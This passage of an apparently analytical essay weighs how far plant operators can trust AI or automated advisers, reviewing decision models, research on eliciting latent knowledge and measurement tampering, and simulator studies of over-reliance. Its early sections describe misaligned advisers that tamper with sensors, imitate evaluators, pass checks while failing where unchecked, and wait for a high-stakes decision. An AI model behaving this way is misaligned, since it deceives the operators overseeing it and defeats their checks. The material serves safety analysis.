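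Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting what the AI learns about each patient. Suppose the attribute singles out just under 20 percent of patients instead of 40. An aligned AI can then bring a gain of at most about 0.2, and a misaligned one can cause a loss of at most about 0.2. The misaligned AI cannot persuade the hospital to treat the other patients, because it would have to claim that the treatment works for at least half of them. Since they make up more than 80 percent of all patients, that would mean the treatment works for more than the known 40 percent.

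How much the hospital should reveal depends on the probability that the AI is aligned. In this example, it should provide the 40/60 attribute if it puts that probability above 2/3, the narrower attribute if it puts it between 1/2 and 2/3, and nothing if it puts it below 1/2. No attribute keeps the whole benefit and removes the risk, because the AI needs the same freedom to single out patients whether it is helping or harming them.

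In a plant, batches of feed might take the place of patients, and a hotter run the place of the treatment. But the hospital is protected because it knows the 40 percent figure. A plant that cannot test the effects of hotter runs may not know how often they help, so it has fewer facts against which to check a misaligned adviser's advice.

*Robust Trust* gives another reason to withhold information from the adviser. In its model, the person never gains from telling the adviser what they privately know, because they can combine that knowledge with the adviser's report themselves. An operator who withholds some evidence can also compare the advice with it.

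### Actions that make the readings look right

That comparison works only if, as Dworczak and Smolin assume, the operator's evidence is independent of the adviser's once the true state is fixed. A recommended action can break this assumption by changing what the operator's instruments show.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an imaginary building called the SmartVault. An AI controls the building's equipment to protect a diamond, and people watch the diamond through a camera. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out a sequence whose predicted pictures people would rate highly. Some of these sequences protect the diamond, but others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the pictures look just as good. Many sequences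 are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the pictures.

An AI adviser in a plant could recommend an action that only appears to work, without any intention to deceive. Suppose engineers train it to keep a reactor's temperature reading within limits, and the reading comes from one sensor near an inlet. The adviser could recommend sending extra cool gas through that inlet, which would lower the reading while the rest of the bed overheated. An operator who followed the recommendation would see the lower reading on the panel and think the reactor had cooled.

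Christiano and colleagues recommend using several independent sensors but do not want to rely on them, because more sophisticated plans might fool them all and users would have to keep adding sensors to protect themselves from their own system. Users can also keep one sensor whose readings the adviser never receives, in training or in use. The adviser will not have learned to produce good readings on that sensor, although an action that fools the other sensors may also fool this one.

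Sensors also fail on their own. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes strange readings caused by measurement errors from those caused by changes in the process that produces the measured quantity. In its causal model, a measurement error changes the measured variable, while a process change alters the real variable behind it. In the reactor, a faulty thermometer is an example of the first and a hot spot is an example of the second, and the two can look alike on a chart.

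Christiano and colleagues would prefer to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there. To predict what a tampered camera will show, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering, so they consider training a second component, the reporter, to answer such questions. People can supply correct answers only in simple cases, and two kinds of reporter fit those cases equally well. The "direct translator" puts what the AI has worked out into human terms, while the "human simulator" gives the answer a person would reach from the pictures. Their answers differ only when the pictures mislead people, which is when the answer matters. If the people who label the training data make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

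*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into theorems. One of its examples is a capable AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. Until the station's wind gauge jams and shows "no wind", the AI gives the same answers whether training rewarded true answers about the weather or agreement with the report. After that, an AI rewarded for true answers will estimate the wind from the other measurements, while one rewarded for agreement will answer that there is no wind.

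The first theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training that the AI can learn to predict. Every fully capable AI then learns to give the answers that the evaluators would accept, and is therefore dishonest. The second theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that does not favour one equally capable AI over another may then produce either an honest AI or one that imitates the evaluators. This theorem does not establish how often training produces an imitator, and it does not rule out methods that look inside the AI instead of judging only its answers.

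Researchers have tried such methods on small problems. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four data sets in which all the measurements can look good even when the outcome is bad. One consists of short computer programs that simulate the diamond story. A program might replace the diamond with an equally hard rock and alter the functions that report the vault's shine and contents, so that all three measurements still suggest a diamond.

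The detectors had trustworthy labels only for simple cases, in which measurements and outcomes always agreed. Several detectors that used a language model's internal activity beat simple baselines on most of the data sets. One learned from cases in which the measurements disagreed, and it did best on stories about an AI with a profit target. On the data set closest to ordinary practice, where the task was to judge whether programs that passed their tests were correct, every method did much worse than a detector trained on the true answers.

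Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors that use a model's internal activity to flag cases unlike those in its training. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all tasks and models, and Johnston and colleagues judge that high-stakes use needs further advances. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model under many levels of oversight, telling it which level applies, and then asking it in use to answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model generalizing to an evaluator better than any in its training.

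### Where the alignment probability would come from

Dworczak and Smolin take α as given, but an operator has to estimate it, most obviously from a record of verified advice. Suppose an operator starts out 80 percent sure that the adviser is aligned, and thinks a misaligned one would pass any given check half the time. Three passes in a row multiply the odds of alignment by eight, from 4 to 1 to 32 to 1. The operator is then 97 percent sure, which is enough to accept the change that risks 20 to gain 1.

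But a misaligned adviser might go wrong only where nobody can check. It would then pass every check, as an aligned one would, so the odds would stay at 4 to 1 however many checks it passed. Friedl and colleagues' second theorem makes this a serious possibility, since ordinary training can produce an adviser that behaves well wherever its evaluators can judge it. The theorem does not give the probability of this outcome, so it cannot supply a value for α either.

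Hidden tests might help. Fudenberg and Liang describe a 2024 proposal by Chen and colleagues to give an AI many tasks without revealing which are real. A misaligned AI that cannot remember earlier tasks well enough to tell tests from real tasks will either eventually reveal itself in a test or behave well throughout to avoid detection. Plant operators could use simulated faults with known right answers as tests, provided the simulation is realistic enough that the AI cannot tell it from the real plant.

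Fudenberg and Liang also cite cases of language models that deceived people or gamed their training, but these do not give a probability for one adviser in one plant. Nobody could justify choosing an estimate of 96 percent over one of 94, yet in the example the two lead to opposite decisions. It is more practical to work out the threshold first, then ask whether anyone has grounds to claim that the adviser exceeds it. For a change that could lose 1,000 to gain 1, the threshold is 99.9 percent, and the operator should look for independent evidence instead.

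### Whether the worst case is too harsh

Most faulty advisers are not trying to cause the greatest possible loss. To see how much the 20/21 threshold depends on that worst case, we can replace it with milder kinds of failure and keep the value of an honest adviser at 0.5 per decision.

| What the adviser does when it is not honest and fully informed | Average payoff per decision | Alignment probability needed |
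|---|---|---|
| Recommends the change only when it is wrong | −10 | 95.2% |
| Always recommends the change | −9.5 | 95.0% |
| Recommends the change at random, half the time | −4.75 | 90.5% |
| Gives the right answer nine times in ten | −0.55 | 52.4% |
| Never recommends the change | 0 | any above 0 |

The worst case is barely worse than an adviser that recommends the change every time, because losses of 20 far outweigh gains of 1. An adviser can have that bias without being hostile. For example, one tuned to this week's output might recommend more heat in almost any situation, and the worst-case threshold is about right for it.

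The 95 percent rule is much too strict for an adviser that is merely less accurate than hoped. If α is 0.8 and the adviser is otherwise right nine times in ten, an operator who followed its advice would gain 0.29 per decision on average, and one who applied the rule would give up that gain. The operator therefore needs to know which kind of failure is likely, especially how often a faulty adviser would recommend the costly action when it is wrong.

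A single alignment probability can also hide differences between kinds of advice. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) allows for degrees of misalignment. It finds that delegating a particular kind of problem can be rational even if the AI's values differ moderately from the user's, as long as its better accuracy or wider range of options brings enough benefit, but that delegating every kind of problem is rational only with nearly perfect alignment. For example, an adviser that cares only about this week's output may want the same feed rate as the operator but a very different temperature. The operator could reasonably follow its advice on feed rate and reject its advice on temperature.

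### When the same adviser keeps giving advice

Both economic models describe a single decision, and Fudenberg and Liang leave repeated interaction as an open question. Extending the example with a gain of 1 and a loss of 20 gives some idea of what repetition changes. Suppose an operator faces 100 such decisions with the same fully informed adviser, which is either always aligned or always misaligned.

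If a wrong change shows up immediately, the operator can stop following the adviser after the first one. An aligned adviser brings an average gain of 50 over the 100 decisions, while a misaligned one causes a loss of at most 20. If α is the probability that the adviser is aligned, following the advice is worthwhile when 50α > 20(1 − α), so the threshold for α falls from 95 to about 29 percent.

If each result appears only after another 50 decisions, the operator keeps following a misaligned adviser until then and loses about 520 in all. The threshold rises to about 91 percent. If results never appear, the operator never has a reason to stop and loses about 1,000 over the 100 decisions if the adviser is misaligned. The threshold then returns to 20/21, however many decisions there are.

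Immediate feedback protects the operator less when the stakes vary. Suppose a wrong change would cause a loss of 1,000 at one of the 100 decisions, somewhere before the end, and a loss of 20 at each of the others. A misaligned adviser could recommend no changes before the high-stakes decision, giving the operator nothing to object to, and then recommend the change at that decision if it was wrong. Even with immediate feedback, that possibility raises the threshold from 29 percent to about 91 percent.

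## Experiments with simulated plants

In a simulated plant, experimenters know what is really wrong, so they can have an automated aid give false advice at a chosen moment and record who accepts it.

### Trust and self-confidence in a pasteurisation plant

In the 1990s, the psychologists Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray published experiments in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, using either automatic or manual control. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, cite Lee and Moray's finding that a single failure can reduce trust considerably. Muir and Moray also found that distrust of one function carried over to others, according to Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*.

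Lee and Moray found that people's use of the automation depended on their self-confidence as well as their trust. People tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than their own manual control, and to take over when they trusted it less. An operator may therefore come to rely more on an adviser because their own skill has faded, even if they trust the adviser no more than before. When outcomes are hidden, self-confidence has no better basis than trust, because an operator who never learns whether the adviser chose good reactor temperatures doesn't learn whether their own choices were good either.

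### A life-support system with a diagnostic aid

The pasteurisation studies recorded when people used automatic control. But someone who accepts advice may have checked it thoroughly or not at all. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied this checking with AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Its subsystems automatically keep oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions within limits until a fault occurs, such as a valve sticking open or a sensor failing.

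A master alarm then comes on and an aid displays a diagnosis. The participant has to send a repair order that matches the real fault. The repair takes 60 seconds. If the order was right, the alarm turns green. Otherwise it stays red, and the participant has to keep the system stable by hand and try again. The participant also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears, so checking the diagnosis competes with other work.

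The readings that could confirm or refute the diagnosis are hidden. Clicking on a tank, flow meter or history graph shows its reading for ten seconds, and the software logs every click. Manzey and colleagues worked out beforehand which readings are needed to check each diagnosis. A simple fault needs two, and a harder one needs three or four. The hardest need two readings plus two actions on the system, to tell apart two faults that look alike. The checking score is the percentage of these steps that the participant completes between the alarm and the first repair order. A broader score also counts readings that are useful but not essential.

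This gives researchers the standard they need to judge whether someone is complacent. The standard is strict because it counts every skipped reading as a shortfall, however long the reading takes and however rarely the aid is wrong. But the researchers had told participants that the aid was imperfect and that they should check its diagnoses, so participants who skipped a reading were at least departing from instructions.

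### Following a false diagnosis

In the first of two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 56 engineering students trained on one day and ran the system for five 40-minute blocks on another. Fourteen worked by hand throughout, and the other 42 had an aid in the three middle blocks. The aid gave some participants only a diagnosis and gave others a diagnosis and a list of actions. For the rest, it also carried out the actions once the participant had confirmed them. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed the nineteenth.

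While the aid was right, students who had it diagnosed about 100 percent of faults correctly, compared with 91 percent for those working by hand. But when it gave a false diagnosis, 18 of the 42 students with the aid accepted it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the readings were clear enough to diagnose it without advice.

These figures give a rough idea of how reliable such an aid must be to be worth having. Correct advice raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points. False advice lowered it from 93 to 57 percent, a drop of about 36 points. If q is the share of diagnoses that are false, the aid improves accuracy overall when

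9 × (1 − q) > 36 × q, so q < 0.2

In the experiment q was 1 in 19, and the students were better off with the aid on average. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious and assumes that people would keep accepting false diagnoses at the same rate. If errors caused by false advice were ten times as serious as those that good advice prevents, the aid would have to be wrong less than about 2.4 percent of the time for students to benefit on average.

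The degree of automation made no significant difference to how many people accepted the false diagnosis. In groups of 14, six accepted it with the least automated aid, seven with the intermediate one and five with the most automated. But students whose aid also carried out the repair settled on a diagnosis faster, in 21 seconds on average compared with 28 for the others, although all three aids gave the same diagnoses. For the hardest faults, they tended to open the readings but skip the extra actions that would have shown whether the diagnosis was right. When they had to work by hand again in the last block, they kept the oxygen level within limits slightly less well than in the first, while the other two groups had improved. Their ability to diagnose faults had not declined, but they had gone only two hours without practising it unaided.

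Bahner and colleagues found even more over-reliance with an earlier version of the task. Of 23 engineering students, 74 percent followed a false diagnosis that came after 11 correct ones. Those who caught the error had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings on the first nine faults, compared with 49 percent among those who followed it.

### Looking without seeing

Incomplete checks explain only some of these errors. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, about a fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings.

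The time students spent on each reading suggests that those who missed the false diagnosis didn't notice the contradiction, rather than noticing it and deciding to believe the aid. They looked at each reading for about as long as usual, while students who caught the false diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, as one would expect if they had seen something odd.

In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, 88 engineering students used the most automated aid, which gave a false diagnosis at the end. When a student accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the student had seen. Eleven students accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had skipped necessary readings, and the other five had opened them all. Of those five, four could not correctly report what they had looked at. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard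 level, which would have supported the diagnosis, when it had been much lower. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not give a clear reason for following it. Among the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

The students answered after making their decision, so some may have reconstructed the readings from the diagnosis they had just accepted. But that would not explain why students in the first experiment did not look at contradictory readings any longer than at normal ones. Manzey and colleagues compare the effect to inattentional blindness, in which people look straight at something and do not notice it.

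This lowers the value of a check. In the checking rule, d is the chance that a check finds an existing error. In the first experiment, 24 students rejected the false diagnosis. Even if all 24 had opened every necessary reading, only 24 out of 35 complete checks would have found the error, so d was at most 69 percent. The same calculation for the second experiment gives at most 94 percent. In these checks, a few readings plainly contradicted the aid. A plant's software can record that an operator opened the right screens before accepting a recommendation, but this is weak evidence that the operator took in what they showed.

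Training that tells operators to give more weight to contradictory evidence may help those who see it and discount it, but only one of the 11 students clearly did that.

### What people learn from failures

The second experiment also tested whether seeing the aid fail makes people more careful. For half of the 88 students, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session. All the students then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the false one at the end.

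Nine of the 44 students with no earlier experience of a false diagnosis followed the final one, compared with two of the 44 who had met one before. That is a difference of only seven people, but in the long sessions, students who had seen an early failure also checked more thoroughly, opening 97 percent of the necessary readings compared with 92 percent for the others. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times before the final failure made no significant difference to how many students followed the false diagnosis.

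After an early failure, students' ratings of their trust dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking stayed almost complete even after their trust had returned. Plant managers who used a trust questionnaire to judge whether operators had become careless again could therefore be wrong.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report on the same 88 students, describes two feedback loops behind such changes. One resembles the loop that Lee and See describe, in which trust grows and checking declines while the aid seems to work. In the other, a failure lowers trust and increases checking. The second loop had a strong effect in AutoCAMS, but it starts only when people notice a failure, so slow damage to a catalyst would not trigger it.

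#### Why missed alarms did not improve the checking of diagnoses

An aid can also fail by not reporting a fault. Bahner and colleagues trained half of their students with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the rest with one that worked perfectly. They warned all the students that the aid might fail.

In the test that followed, students who had experienced missed alarms watched the system more closely while the aid reported nothing wrong. They opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for those who had only received the warning. When the aid first missed a fault in the test, 18 percent of those who had experienced missed alarms failed to notice it in time, compared with 80 percent of the others. At the second missed fault, after both groups had experienced a missed alarm, the figures were 18 and 22 percent.

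None of this made them check diagnoses more carefully. On the first nine faults, both groups opened about 60 percent of the relevant readings. Both also followed the false diagnosis at about the same rate, but this comparison is less informative because the aid had already missed faults in both groups.

The difference makes sense because a missed alarm shows that the aid can fail to report a fault, which gives operators reason to check the system when there is no alarm. It is not direct evidence about the diagnoses the aid gives after an alarm. The training even gave students some reason to trust those diagnoses, because the aid had correctly diagnosed all eight faults it detected. Bahner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the opposite result, in which false diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch the system more closely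 when there was no alarm.

The students' trust had what Lee and See call functional specificity, which calibrated trust requires. This specificity is harder to reconcile with Muir and Moray's finding that distrust spreads from one function to another. But Bahner and colleagues tested only 23 students, so they could easily have missed a moderate spread of distrust.

Bahner and colleagues conclude that training needs to expose operators to failures of every function they will rely on. This is difficult when outcomes are hard to test. A trainer can let operators follow a bad feed-rate recommendation and see the yield drop within the hour. To show them the result of bad temperature advice, the trainer has to know which advice is bad and needs a simulator that reproduces years of catalyst decay. If the lesson from feed rates does not carry over, operators could finish the course more wary only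 of the advice they can easily check.

#### Checking more when tired

People may also check an aid's advice more without having seen it fail. In another AutoCAMS experiment, 32 engineering students worked one session during the day and one from four to eight in the morning, when they had been awake for more than 20 hours. The aid gave its first false diagnosis in the second session, which was at night for half of them. Seven of the 16 students who received it during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night.

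At night, the students opened 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent by day, and took about three seconds longer to check each diagnosis. They may have known that they were tired and tried to make up for it. The extra care slowed their responses to the icon in the side task, and they reported more effort. It is unclear how long they could have kept this up, because one night in a laboratory with researchers watching is weak evidence of how carefully someone would work on a fifth night shift in a row.

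The same simulator and similar participants have thus produced very different rates of over-reliance.

| Experiment | Participants given a false diagnosis | Followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 74% |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 42 | 43% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment, no earlier false diagnosis | 44 | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment, one earlier false diagnosis | 44 | 5% |
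| Sleep experiment, by day | 16 | 44% |
| Sleep experiment, at night | 16 | 6% |

In another experiment that Manzey and colleagues cite, the rate was 21 percent. The experiments differed in the amount of practice, the version of the task and what the aid had done before, and most groups were small, so none of these percentages can serve as an estimate for a real control room. The comparisons within each experiment are more useful, because the researchers assigned people to conditions at random or balanced the order of conditions.

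### AI recommendations in a formaldehyde plant

The AutoCAMS aid gave the diagnoses the experimenters had chosen. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI adviser that worked out its own recommendations for a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air.

The adviser uses a probabilistic model of parts of the plant. It first looks for readings that do not fit together, using the measure

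conflict = log [P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … × P(eₙ) / P(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)]

where e₁ to eₙ are the readings and settings it observes. The numerator is how likely they would be together if they were unrelated, and the denominator is how likely the model considers the actual combination. A value above zero indicates a conflict. For example, automatic control is usually on, and the flow of nitrogen into the methanol tank is sometimes low. But automatic control should keep the flow up, so the two together suggest a fault. The adviser then looks for a fault that would explain the combination, such as a failed control valve.

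To choose an action, the adviser forecasts the tank's condition for the next ten minutes, one minute at a time, and compares the expected losses from the possible outcomes, such as the tank imploding. In the nitrogen example, it recommends switching to manual control and setting the flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, which learned by trial and error, then proposes an exact value, such as 5.6. If that value falls outside the recommended range, the adviser discards it and gives only the range.

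Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 23 people who had only on-screen procedures with 25 who also had the AI adviser. Most were students. Each person dealt with three failures. In the first, the tank's automatic pressure control failed. In the second, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the operator had to switch to a slow backup while reducing the pump's power. In the third, a cooling fault threatened to overheat the reactor, and the operator had to control its temperature while someone repaired the fault on site.

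| Failure | Average reaction time without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Reactor cooling | 190 seconds | 117 seconds (difference not significant) |

The AI helped most with the two tank failures. But reaction time was the time until the operator switched the failed control from automatic to manual, which was also the AI's first recommendation, so it partly reflects how promptly people followed the AI. The AI group also did better in the tank failures on a broader grade, which for those failures reflected how quickly the operator cleared the low-pressure alarm. The difference was clear for the pressure failure and borderline for the nitrogen failure. The grades did not differ for the reactor, the hardest of the three.

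The evidence on workload is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Mietkiewicz and colleagues write in the abstract that the AI can reduce cognitive workload, but the overall workload score did not differ significantly between the groups. Of its six components, only frustration was lower with the AI, with p-values of 0.02 to 0.04. If the six were independent and the AI had no effect, at least one would have a p-value below 0.05 about a quarter of the time. Average heart rate was also lower in the AI group, but the difference was only borderline significant.

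The researchers measured situation awareness by interrupting each scenario three times to ask what was happening, what the participant planned to do and what result they expected. Participants with the AI scored lower overall, and especially on the questions about monitoring and intervention. In a questionnaire after each scenario, however, the two groups rated their awareness about the same, which fits Endsley's finding that such ratings correspond poorly with objective measures. People using the AI may therefore not have known that they understood less.

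Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people who worked through the procedures took longer but came to understand the situation better. That understanding would matter mainly when the AI was wrong, but the researchers report no condition in which it gave false advice. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the loss of awareness would have made people worse at catching an error, or how much of the gain in speed would have remained if they had needed to check its advice.

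#### Having an adviser and using it

The comparison seems to come from a larger experiment with 92 participants. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, describe four groups of 23, with the same plant and the same three failures. The first group had paper procedures and an unsorted list of alarms. The second had paper procedures and a list that put the important alarms first. The third had sorted alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had the AI as well. The counts differ slightly between the papers, but the papers should not be treated as independent evidence for the AI's benefits.

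The researchers' observations of participants' behaviour qualify the comparison. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reports that many participants who had the AI preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they had too little time to follow a procedure. Several didn't notice its suggestions at once, and others skipped crucial steps.

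Some participants tried to follow both the AI and the procedures, which overlapped. When they thought the two conflicted, they tended to stop using the AI. The average for the AI group therefore combines people who followed its advice closely with people who hardly used it. It measures the effect of having the adviser available, which may be what a plant manager wants to know, but not how well people judged individual recommendations.

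These observations also make the reliance problem look less one-sided than it does in AutoCAMS, where a participant who rejects the aid has to diagnose the fault alone. In the formaldehyde plant, people could fall back on a written procedure, and many did. Replacing a plant's procedures with an AI adviser would remove a source of confusion, but also an independent source of guidance.

### Why the right answer is easier to find in a simulator

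Manzey and colleagues note that whenever the aid in AutoCAMS gave a false diagnosis, the available readings unequivocally contradicted it. Student participants could open these readings in under a minute, and if they sent the wrong repair order anyway, the alarm was still red a minute later. An operator considering whether to run a reactor hotter has no readings that would settle the question and gets no such signal afterwards.

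The formaldehyde experiment also relied on known answers. Amazu and colleagues scored accuracy by the squared distance between the operator's setting and the middle of the range given in the written procedure. This is reasonable for a nitrogen valve, because engineers have worked out the correct setting, but in a control task without an agreed setting, the same score would measure how closely operators followed the procedure.

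The AutoCAMS results are more worrying in one respect because the advice was easy to check. Many students accepted wrong advice that they could have refuted with two to four readings, even after an explicit warning to check it. People seem unlikely to detect more errors when the evidence is slower and less clear. They might reject more advice overall if they knew they could not check it, but the AutoCAMS results can't show whether they would.

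The students worked with the aid for a few hours at most, while operators may use an adviser for years. Manzey and colleagues say that the short sessions may have led them to underestimate the loss of manual skill. Failures were also close together, with one false diagnosis after every 5 to 20 correct ones. An operator who meets one a year gets far fewer reminders to check, and the effect of an early failure, which the researchers observed over two hours, may fade before the next one.

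Most participants were also engineering students with a few hours of training on the system. Licensed operators know their plants much better and have more to lose, though that may not make them better at catching wrong advice. The students' inexperience cannot fully explain the errors in AutoCAMS, since 13 of 14 participants with the same training diagnosed the critical fault correctly when no aid offered them an answer.

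## Studies of licensed operators in full-scale simulators

Researchers need licensed nuclear operators and something close to a real plant to test whether years of training protect operators from bad advice. A full-scope simulator calculates in real time how the whole plant behaves, from the reactor to the turbine, and a full-scale one also reproduces the control room at its true size. If a crew closes a valve, pressures and temperatures change elsewhere, alarms follow, and several problems can develop at once.

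Studies of licensed operators in full-scale simulators are rare, partly because licensed operators are scarce and are needed at their plants. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Watkins, Grasso and colleagues (2022) also attribute the rarity to variation between crews, who can reach a good outcome by many routes. Two crews that start with the same fault may therefore soon face different situations. The NRC's researchers limit this variation by having one of their own team play the senior operator. This makes the results easier to compare, but the crew no longer makes all its own decisions.

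### The lumberjack effect

The lumberjack effect is named after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. More automation is predicted to improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but to make performance worse when it fails, because operators lose more situation awareness. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is the degree of automation), give the example of software that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. The more the software does, the better surgeons should perform while it works, and the worse they should perform when it makes an error.

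The main evidence is a meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, which combined 18 experiments that varied the degree of automation. Each experiment measured performance with the automation, and either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness before one. The tasks were too different for the team to average the results directly, so they ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and checked whether the results rose or fell in the same order. Overall, more automation went with better routine performance and less workload, but worse performance after failures and lower situation awareness.

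Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had participants who were not students. By the meta-analysis's ranking, routine performance improved with automation in just one of the four, which tested airline pilots in a full-scope simulator. Performance showed no trend in two others and got worse in the fourth, where military personnel planned routes for unmanned aircraft.

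Endsley, who defends the lumberjack effect, notes that some of these studies were very small. The one on unmanned aircraft had six participants, and another had three in each condition. She also reads the study of 20 air-traffic controllers as support for the effect, although it is scored zero on every outcome in the ranking. The controllers did better with a conflict-detection aid than by hand when the aid was reliable. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse with it than by hand, though chance could easily have produced that difference (p = 0.14).

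### A stuck valve and four degrees of automation

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with eight licensed crews of three in a full-scope nuclear simulator. The data appear to come from a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, which Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) had reanalysed in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. The crews used a computerised system that helped them carry out written procedures. Each crew worked with all four of its settings, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation.

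Every scenario began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief valves. For about half an hour, the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that each relief valve closed afterwards. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew was expected to close a block valve coupled to it. The automation could not continue because the relief system was not in the state the next step required.

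A disturbance, such as a leak or an electrical fault, then made the plant use its relief valves, and the faulty one stuck again. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, which opened the valves once more. Each time, the crew had to close the block valve quickly to keep the plant from losing coolant and cooling too fast. The faulty valve and the disturbance differed between the four scenarios, which the researchers randomly assigned to the degrees of automation.

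The researchers measured the crews' response times, task performance, workload and situation awareness. To measure situation awareness, they asked operators to rate the importance of eight process parameters after each scenario. The operators' score depended on how often they agreed with plant experts about which parameters mattered.

More automation had no significant effect on how quickly or how well the crews dealt with the stuck valve, and it did not reduce their workload. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. This trend accounted for 30 percent of the variation in the scores (p = 0.01), but a test for any difference among the four conditions, without assuming a trend, was borderline (p = 0.05). Operators, however, reported more difficulty with the procedures as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded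 that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

In an experiment at the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after failures. The experiment is weak evidence about licensed crews because participants worked alone and most were engineers. The reported statistics also imply that only about six people took part.

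In a 2009 study at Halden, automation brought the simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers looked for moments when operators had lost track of the process and found 17 candidates. Plant experts examined these, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. But the study did not vary the degree of automation, so it cannot show whether operators would have done better with less automation.

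It is also hard to decide what counts as more automation. Plant experts had classified six realistic scenarios by degree of automation for a 1998 experiment, and Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification from records of what each automatic device had done. They could justify almost any classification, depending on which devices they included and whether they counted activations or added up durations. The procedure experiments avoid this problem by changing only one system, but it is harder to avoid for a plant manager who wants to know whether a whole control room is "too automated".

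### Whether the experiment tested the effect

The most important objection from Wickens and colleagues is that the procedure system never failed. The failure was in a relief valve, and a working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, however highly automated the aid is. They argue that a test of the lumberjack effect should have withdrawn the aid without warning, made it suggest a wrong step, or made it fail to report the valve's state.

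Endsley agrees with most of their criticisms but not with this one. She considers a fault that the automation cannot handle typical of many failures in practice. But when an aid stops because it can't complete a step, the crew knows that it has to work out what to do, whereas a crew given a plausible but wrong recommendation first has to notice that something is wrong. The experiment tested only the first situation, and bad advice about a reactor's temperature would usually create the second.

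Wickens and colleagues also object to the questionnaire used to measure situation awareness, because it tests whether operators know which plant conditions matter but not whether they know what those conditions are. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. To judge advice to run a reactor hotter, an operator needs to know both that the pressure drop across the catalyst matters and that it has been climbing for days. Endsley adds that operators answered the questionnaire at the end, when they might have worked out what they had not understood during the fault.

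In reply, Skraaning and Jamieson say that nobody has a fully validated measure of situation awareness for process control. They chose this questionnaire because the usual method interrupts operators at work. They also argue that the valve fault recurred throughout each scenario, so operators had to keep track of it rather than recall an isolated event. These are good reasons for trying the questionnaire, but it still measures whether operators know what matters rather than whether they know what is happening.

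The small sample is a more serious problem for the results on performance than for those on awareness. With eight crews, a comparison between two degrees of automation has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a moderate loss of performance. A real fall in the awareness score is much less likely to have appeared as a significant rise.

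Jamieson and Skraaning defended their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020). They added equivalent data from two more scenarios, which raised the statistical power to 0.94, and still found no effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). The added data resolve much of the objection about sample size, but not the objection that the aid never failed.

The experiment also had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between crews' gains in normal work and their losses during failures. It could test only the predicted losses and the predicted fall in workload.

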